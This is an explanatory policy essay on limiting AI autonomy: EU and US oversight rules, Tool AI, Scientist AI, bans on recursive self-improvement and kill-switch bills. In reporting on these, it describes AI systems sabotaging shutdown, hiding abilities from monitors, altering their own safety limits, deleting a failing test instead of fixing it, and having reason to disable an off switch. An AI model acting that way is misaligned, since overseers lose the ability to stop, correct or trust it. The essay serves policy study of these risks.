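Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

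The strictest rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. The article would usually not cover an ordinary shopping agent.

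The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still have too little time to read each action. Article 14 sets no maximum workload, so a firm might argue that 29 seconds per action was enough. A regulator could test that claim by adding fake harmful actions to the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

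In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it six days later. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, one year to write standards for the secure use of AI agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would explain how an organisation can keep an inventory of the agents on its systems, verify who built them, monitor them and withdraw their access at any time.

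The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Sabin (2026) writes in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, and that federal agencies would have to apply them too. That could spread the standards widely, since many software suppliers want government customers. The bill would mostly help organisations discover which agents they have, which they need to know before they can limit them. It doesn't require a person to approve anything. A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, which is closer to autonomy certificates.

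### Whether tools stay tools

Under the strictest limit on autonomy, a system may give advice but never act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user.

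In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains it to the user, including its likely effects and the alternatives. If that is the only difference, developers could make a very powerful system much safer by leaving out the step where it carries out the action.

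Yudkowsky replied the same year that the explanation hides much of the difficulty. A plan may have thousands of consequences, and the tool has to identify which of them its user would care about. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but someone following a plan for a new drug or an economic reform may be unable to spot a comparable flaw.

The essayist Gwern Branwen objected in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that even if tools are safer, people will turn them into agents because agents are more useful. A person who must approve each step slows the system down, and a competitor who removes that person will win wherever speed matters, as in stock trading. Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on should learn faster than one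 that passively answers questions.

The market has moved as Gwern predicted. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. By December 2026, OpenAI was selling such agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send emails and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told Fortune (2026) in January that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible".

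Gwern's claim about intelligence has held up fairly well too. Developers now train leading models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful sequences of steps, and this improves the models' answers even when they have no tools. Whether a system is a tool or an agent therefore depends on its training as well as its permissions.

Still, users of the new agents decide which accounts to connect, and coding agents stop to ask questions. Companies have kept some limits where mistakes can do serious damage. Gwern's argument is also about companies that are free to remove the person. It gives good reason to doubt voluntary limits, but it doesn't show that a legal duty would fail. If the law requires every bank to document human approval of each loan, no bank can gain an advantage by dropping it.

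Aguirre's current case for Tool AI accepts much of this. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre allows tools a good deal of power and some autonomy, so long as they remain under "meaningful human control". People must make the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, its developer must guarantee the limits on its actions, giving a probability of failure and justifying that figure, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. Ideally, the guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but Aguirre calls extending this to AI "a very ambitious program".

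Aguirre thinks humanity could get almost everything it wants from AI this way, by giving biologists and doctors better tools rather than replacing them. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that people can wait for the remaining benefits until someone can deliver them safely, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. His argument is strong if the delay is a few years and the danger is extinction. It will be less persuasive to people who have an untreatable illness now or who think the danger is remote.

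### Scientist AI

Bengio is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would stay a tool because of how it learns. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They say dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, very little ability to act, and no goals.

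It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available evidence, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. In standard notation, the probability of an answer Y to a question X is

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

where the sum runs over the theories T. Each theory makes a prediction, and the system weights it by how well the evidence supports that theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants to install a software patch. One theory, 90 percent likely, gives a 1 percent chance of a serious failure. The other, 10 percent likely, is that the patch conflicts with another program, and gives a 60 percent chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9 percent. If the owner tolerates no more than 5 percent, the system blocks the patch, even though the likelier theory says it is fine.

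Two features of Scientist AI's training are meant to keep it from forming goals. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies and perhaps their drive to protect themselves. Scientist AI would instead learn from statements labelled with their context, so that it distinguishes what someone wrote from what is true. The training also does not reward it for the effects of its predictions. Otherwise it might learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them, such as an election forecast that sways voters. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it about an imagined world in which its answer has no effect.

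Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. It started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Its main published result is a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). The paper uses a proof to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training encourages that.

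The proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are, which researchers will have to check on real models. According to Be Giant's article from November 2026, researchers were still building the system. The original plan also included a quicker first step of adapting an existing leading model to estimate the risks of an agent's actions. That would be easier to build but have weaker guarantees, since the existing model has already learned to imitate people.

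Even with the proof, a user could still turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a skilled agent would do next and having ordinary software carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers for danger. They also say that laws and treaties are necessary, because a technical fix can't remove the risk of misuse.

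Scientist AI may be most useful as a reviewer of other companies' agents. It could check 1,000 actions without tiring and send a person only the few with a high estimated risk. It would have to be at least as capable as the agent it was checking, or the agent might find harmful actions that Scientist AI would rate as safe. If a law let Scientist AI approve the agent's actions by itself, the agent would again be working without human approval, and safety would depend on how accurate the risk estimates were.

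## Limiting AI systems that build better AI systems

An agent that does AI research without permission may produce a more capable successor, whereas paying bills without permission doesn't make an agent more capable. A limit on recursive self-improvement therefore restricts both what AI systems may do alone and what they can do. It leaves a decision to humans, and it slows the growth in capability that would have followed.

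### Good's argument and the Beijing red line

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

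That proviso is the main reason for a limit. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. A system with bad aims could sabotage the development of its successors. Rapid progress is also a danger. AI might accelerate the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

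In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy itself, improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability without explicit human approval and assistance. Copying belongs in this red line because a thousand copies of an AI system that is good at research can do much more research than one.

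The Beijing wording combines the two kinds of limit. "Without human approval" limits autonomy, and an inspector could check compliance in a company's records. Because "should be able to" limits capability, a company could violate that part just by owning a model that had the skill, even if the model never used it.

### A toy model of the feedback loop

Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that AI ability doubles in T months and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. The total time for n doublings is

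T × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds T / (1 − k) when k is less than 1, however many doublings there are. With a first doubling of 12 months and k = 0.7, any number of doublings would take no more than 12 / 0.3 = 40 months. With k = 1.2, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so growth slows down.

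| Doublings | Growth in ability | Months if k = 0.7 | Months if k = 1 | Months if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 times | 33 | 60 | 89 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 39 | 120 | 312 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 40 | 240 | 2,240 |

Doubling can't continue forever, because at some point chips, data or good ideas run out and k rises above 1. For policy, the important questions are how many doublings happen before then and how much warning people get. In the k = 0.7 column, the first doubling takes a year and the tenth takes about two weeks.

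### Which case the evidence favours

Economists summarise the balance in a number called the returns to research effort, or r. When r is above 1, the growing AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the research, and progress accelerates. In the simplest version, where AI does all the research and twice the effort brings progress twice as fast, the two numbers are related by

k = 2^(1/r − 1)

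Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Those values give a k of about 0.89 to 0.72, which suggests that progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about 18 months.

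Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a leading model can take three months or more to train. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper, shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, a huge AI workforce could make up for a fixed supply of chips by choosing its experiments better. If it can't, most of that workforce would be waiting for chips, and an explosion would happen only in a field where progress came so easily that a constant number of human researchers could have started one.

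Ideas for improving AI systems also run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that can be made only once. In its model, research capacity can grow only as fast as effective compute grows or as the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks, whichever is slower.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. It estimates that for this to happen, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been around 9 percent, though it has been rising lately. In a note for METR (2026), two of the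 same researchers call this calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The best current guess is that AI systems help build better ones, but this feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating on its own. The estimates aren't precise enough to show when it has become strong enough, which is a reason to have a limit ready.

### How far automation has gone at Anthropic

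Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

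Staff opinion supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that Anthropic's best model quadrupled their output. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude.

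AI research involves running experiments as well as writing code, and Claude is extremely good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But for the 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

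The share of research that Claude leads has nonetheless grown quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

The work still left to people now limits how fast AI development can go. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people still do a tenth of the original work at the old speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

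### METR's assessment

These are the company's own figures, so outside checks matter. The most thorough is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of Anthropic's models.

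The published part of the assessment centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

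*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. Taken literally, this means that if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

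Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, the kind on which AI improves fastest.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have multiplied researchers' labour if it has doubled the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project. Progress comes from extra training compute as well as better algorithms, so for the overall pace to double, better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes chips as well as researchers' time. If the two matter about equally, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, allowing for ideas getting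 harder to find.

Cotra thinks this suggests that progress could soon compound very rapidly. I think the same numbers also support a slower forecast. If ten times the labour brings only twice the progress, something other than labour is holding research back, and adding more AI researchers won't remove it. METR's result also covers only one change of pace, and estimating k in the toy model takes at least two doublings. So far, a one-off jump to a faster but steady pace would look the same as compounding progress.

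### What the proposals would do

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a conditional ban on recursive self-improvement. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September. The bill would also forbid models that rewrite their main goals, or their containment and shutdown controls, without human involvement. Both bans would last until the government had put safeguards in place and a new agency had given its approval. The agency would license the training and use of leading models, and independent auditors inside each company would report directly to it.

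On November 6, the day after METR published its assessment, Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to Reason, Casar later told a podcast that a short, "skinny" bill on the subject would be an important priority in the next Congress and might win Republican support. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose list of forbidden traits includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

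The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI systems do AI research, but it would not forbid anything. Its sponsors are George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, federal evaluators could request companies' own figures, including estimates of how much work nobody reviews. Evaluations before release would also have to test a model's ability to do AI research alone. But the power to request figures applies within testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company without an agreement might not have to supply any.

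AI companies and their employees have asked for the means to slow down. In the June post, Favaro and Clark write that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause leading AI development. They expect Anthropic would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune ran a headline saying the company was urging a global pause, which goes further than the post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic had filed to go public a week earlier. In February, the company had dropped its pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance.

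The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. It asks the US government to back international work on the technical and regulatory tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures from employees of leading AI companies by August 2. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

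### Where to draw the line

The METR note explains that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for accelerating growth or for full automation. The broadest definition includes an engineer accepting a line of code suggested by AI, but nobody has yet achieved recursive self-improvement under the narrowest one.

The table lists the cases in order. The third column shows how Khanna's bill might apply, judging by the summary, and the fourth shows how Casar's ban might apply if it copied the wording of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Courts could well disagree with some entries.

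| Case | Beijing red line | Khanna's bill | Casar's ban | Monitoring Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer accepts or rejects each suggested line of code | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Little to measure |
| An agent writes training software and an engineer reviews it | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable | Measured |
| An agent runs experiments towards a goal that people set | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably banned | Measured |
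| Agents choose and run their own experiments on a problem that people set | Arguable | Arguable | Banned | Measured |
| An AI system designs its successor and a person approves the training run | Probably allowed | Probably banned until the agency approves | Banned | Measured |
| An AI system designs, trains and installs its successor without people | Forbidden | Banned until the agency approves | Banned | Measured |

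Anthropic's post and "Pacing the Frontier" have no column because they would not forbid any of these today.

Anthropic already does the work described in the third and fourth rows, so a ban that began there would stop work it does now. Casar's Superintelligence Act bans abilities, so a model that could do what the last row describes would be illegal even if its owner only used it to complete lines of code. Khanna's summary is closer to an autonomy limit in one respect, because it targets models that change their own objectives and controls "on their own".

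A line just before the last row would be the easiest to defend. It needs a precise trigger, and the obvious choice is the start of a large training run. Such runs are rare and use a lot of compute, and the reviewer would have days to think about each. But developers can also improve a model in many small steps after its main training, so a company could have AI systems build better ones on their own without ever starting a large run.

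A better trigger might be the moment a new model takes over research work from the old one. The feedback loop depends on that handover, which Chan and colleagues point out can happen almost immediately. A law could require named people to test the new model, and perhaps an outside auditor to approve it, before it does any AI research. The law could also cover small steps by counting all the changes since the last review together.

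In the toy model, even a modest review would help. Suppose k is 0.7 and reviewers take three months after each doubling. Ten doublings would then take about 69 months instead of 39. More importantly, no doubling could take less than three months, so an infinite number of them could no longer happen in a finite time. By limiting autonomy, the review would also slow the growth of capability, but only if reviewers still took the full three months when everyone around them wanted to move faster.

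A definition based on the handover also addresses much of the complaint, made in Reason, that the existing bill never defines the term. What counts as a new model or as AI research would still be somewhat vague, but much less so than a phrase like "greatly accelerate".

### Work hidden inside companies

An AI company uses its best models internally before anyone outside sees them, and sometimes never releases them. A rule on self-improvement therefore governs work that regulators can't observe from outside the company. Chan and colleagues say current reporting laws either don't cover internal use adequately or don't specify what companies must report.

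Anthropic's August risk report shows that the problem exists even at a company that cooperates. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the company had exceeded twofold overall. The difference matters because Anthropic's own policy treats a doubling as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

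Outsiders learned this because Anthropic gave METR access, and Anthropic could decide what to redact. Khanna's proposal would give resident auditors a right to be on site. Chan and colleagues would require companies to report the share of research that AI systems produce, the pace of algorithmic progress, incidents involving internal systems, and how they decide to expand those systems' use. A regulator could receive the confidential details without publishing them, which would meet Anthropic's concern about helping competitors.

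Measurement alone has limited value because the Monitoring Act, as described, gives its evaluators no power to stop a self-improvement loop if they find one closing. Their findings would still supply the evidence that a later ban would need, and Congress, which has struggled to pass AI laws, may find it easier to agree on measurement than on a ban.

### Rivals who continue

A company that obeys a limit may lose to one that doesn't. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended dropping the pledge by saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors carried on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI leaders that development may soon need to slow down, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

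A national law solves part of this, because it binds every company in the country at once. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a shared framework for pacing their work. Neither approach binds developers abroad. Khanna's bill asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls against dangerous projects in China and elsewhere.

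The main difficulty is verifying compliance. Favaro and Clark point out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Registering chips would help with large runs, but less with research made up of many small experiments, which look much like any other computing.

The toy model suggests that waiting makes an agreement harder. At the start, with k = 0.7, a rival who cheats for six months gains half a doubling. After five doublings, a rival who cheats for six months gains six more, a 64-fold difference in ability. The temptation to cheat, and the fear that others will, would be greatest when the limit mattered most. This favours building the inspection system while the loop is still weak, as "Pacing the Frontier" proposes. It also gives some support to those who want a ban first, because a company that has already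 closed the loop has much more to lose by agreeing to one.

### Lost safety research

AI systems may also help make AI safe, and a broad ban would stop them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers score a method by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own results and the best the strong model can do. Two people had closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute.

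People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, so the project belongs in the fourth row of the table. Casar's ban, with the Superintelligence Act's wording, would forbid the project, and Khanna's might too.

Congress could exempt safety research, but the exemption would be hard to keep narrow. A reliable way for a weak supervisor to train a stronger model is also a way to build stronger models, so a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety research. If the law instead required people to approve any new model before it joined the research, no exemption would be needed, because AI agents could still study supervision, test their ideas on small models and publish the results.

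## Requiring a working kill switch

Approval rules stop an action before it happens, but only if someone listed that action in advance. A kill switch is a human override for actions nobody listed. It limits a system's autonomy rather than its capability, because the system keeps its abilities and acts freely until a person stops it. A law can require developers to keep the ability to stop a running system and, separately, require that someone have the authority to order a shutdown.

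### What there is to switch off

Unplugging one machine would not shut down a widely used model, because its developer runs many copies of the weights at once, usually in several data centres. The developer may also license the model to cloud companies that run more copies for their own customers. Routing software sends each request to a copy with spare capacity, so the developer can intervene in several places.

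| Measure | What the developer does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Caps the number of requests or the compute available | Everything, but more slowly |
| Suspending accounts | Refuses one customer or one pattern of use | Service for everyone else |
| Cutting off users | Refuses all outside requests | The developer's own use of the model |
| Stopping inference | Ends the programs that run the weights | Any software the model has already started elsewhere |

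None of these measures undoes what an agent has already done. Suppose an agent has rented a server, started a program there and sent 40 emails. Stopping inference keeps the agent from deciding what to do next, but the program keeps running until someone finds the server. Stopping inference also leaves the weights intact, so the developer can restart the model after a false alarm.

Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, also counts cutting off a system's internet access as a kill switch. For an agent misbehaving online, this may provide most of the benefit of a full shutdown with much smaller downsides.

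### SB 1047 and the Seoul commitments

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included a shutdown requirement. Before training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The requirement covered the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that others controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

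Sixteen AI companies made a related promise around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would set thresholds for the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep those risks below them. The promise is voluntary and concerns whether to build or release a model, though some newspapers called it a kill switch. A company could keep the promise without being able to stop a model that was already running.

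### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create a federal shutdown duty. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The breach made the bill more urgent but did not inspire it. The posted draft is dated July 13, before the breach became public, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

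The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

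If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Because the threshold is in dollars, a developer can use twice as much compute before the law applies if the price of computing halves. The compute threshold should instead fall, since training also becomes more efficient. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could correct this in the yearly updates that the bill requires.

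The revenue test also has a gap. Read literally, it would exempt a company's first big model until the year after it had earned $500 million, and perhaps every new model, since a new model would have no revenue from the year before. DHS could close most of the gap by counting revenue from a company's earlier models. The law would still not cover models that a company uses only internally, whereas SB 1047 would have covered them from the start of training.

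### Duties and covered incidents

If the bill became law, DHS would have 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would do the detailed work.

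The sponsors stress that the response would be graduated, but the text leaves much of this to DHS. The department must consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a system, disable a single ability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version, though it doesn't have to require any of these.

A company would have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident after becoming aware of it:

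- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorisation.

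Only one of the four requires any harm, and the last is very broad. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a failing software test might delete the test instead, which arguably counts as pursuing an unintended goal. Such small failures are common, so DHS would need to set a sensible minimum for what must be reported, or companies would send it far too many reports.

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. This exclusion is reasonable because a company that had to report every failure it provoked might test less. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill leaves unclear whether a model that has escaped from a test still counts as being tested.

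### Orders, appeals and penalties

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress.

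The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine for months while it fought the order. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would risk more by defying a judge than by paying a fine.

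The bill doesn't require companies to test their switches regularly. It also forgives a violation that results from a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore discover during an emergency that its switch didn't work, and might owe no penalty. A yearly drill, in which the company shuts down part of its service while an inspector watches, would reveal most such defects before an emergency.

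The Act is not law. In late November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in January. If the bill lapses, Lieu will be well placed to revive it, because Democrats take control of the House that month and he has won the fourth-highest post among them.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but leave companies to decide when to use it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu's thresholds a small medical company wouldn't have to build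 one, although its software would stop working if it relied on a model that the government shut down. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act on AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

### The off-switch game

A law requiring a kill switch is useful only if the switch works when someone presses it. An AI system could interfere with the switch even without fearing death. Being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, so almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on.

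*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the paper's model, the machine's goal is to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose that the planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is

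0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it waits and the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

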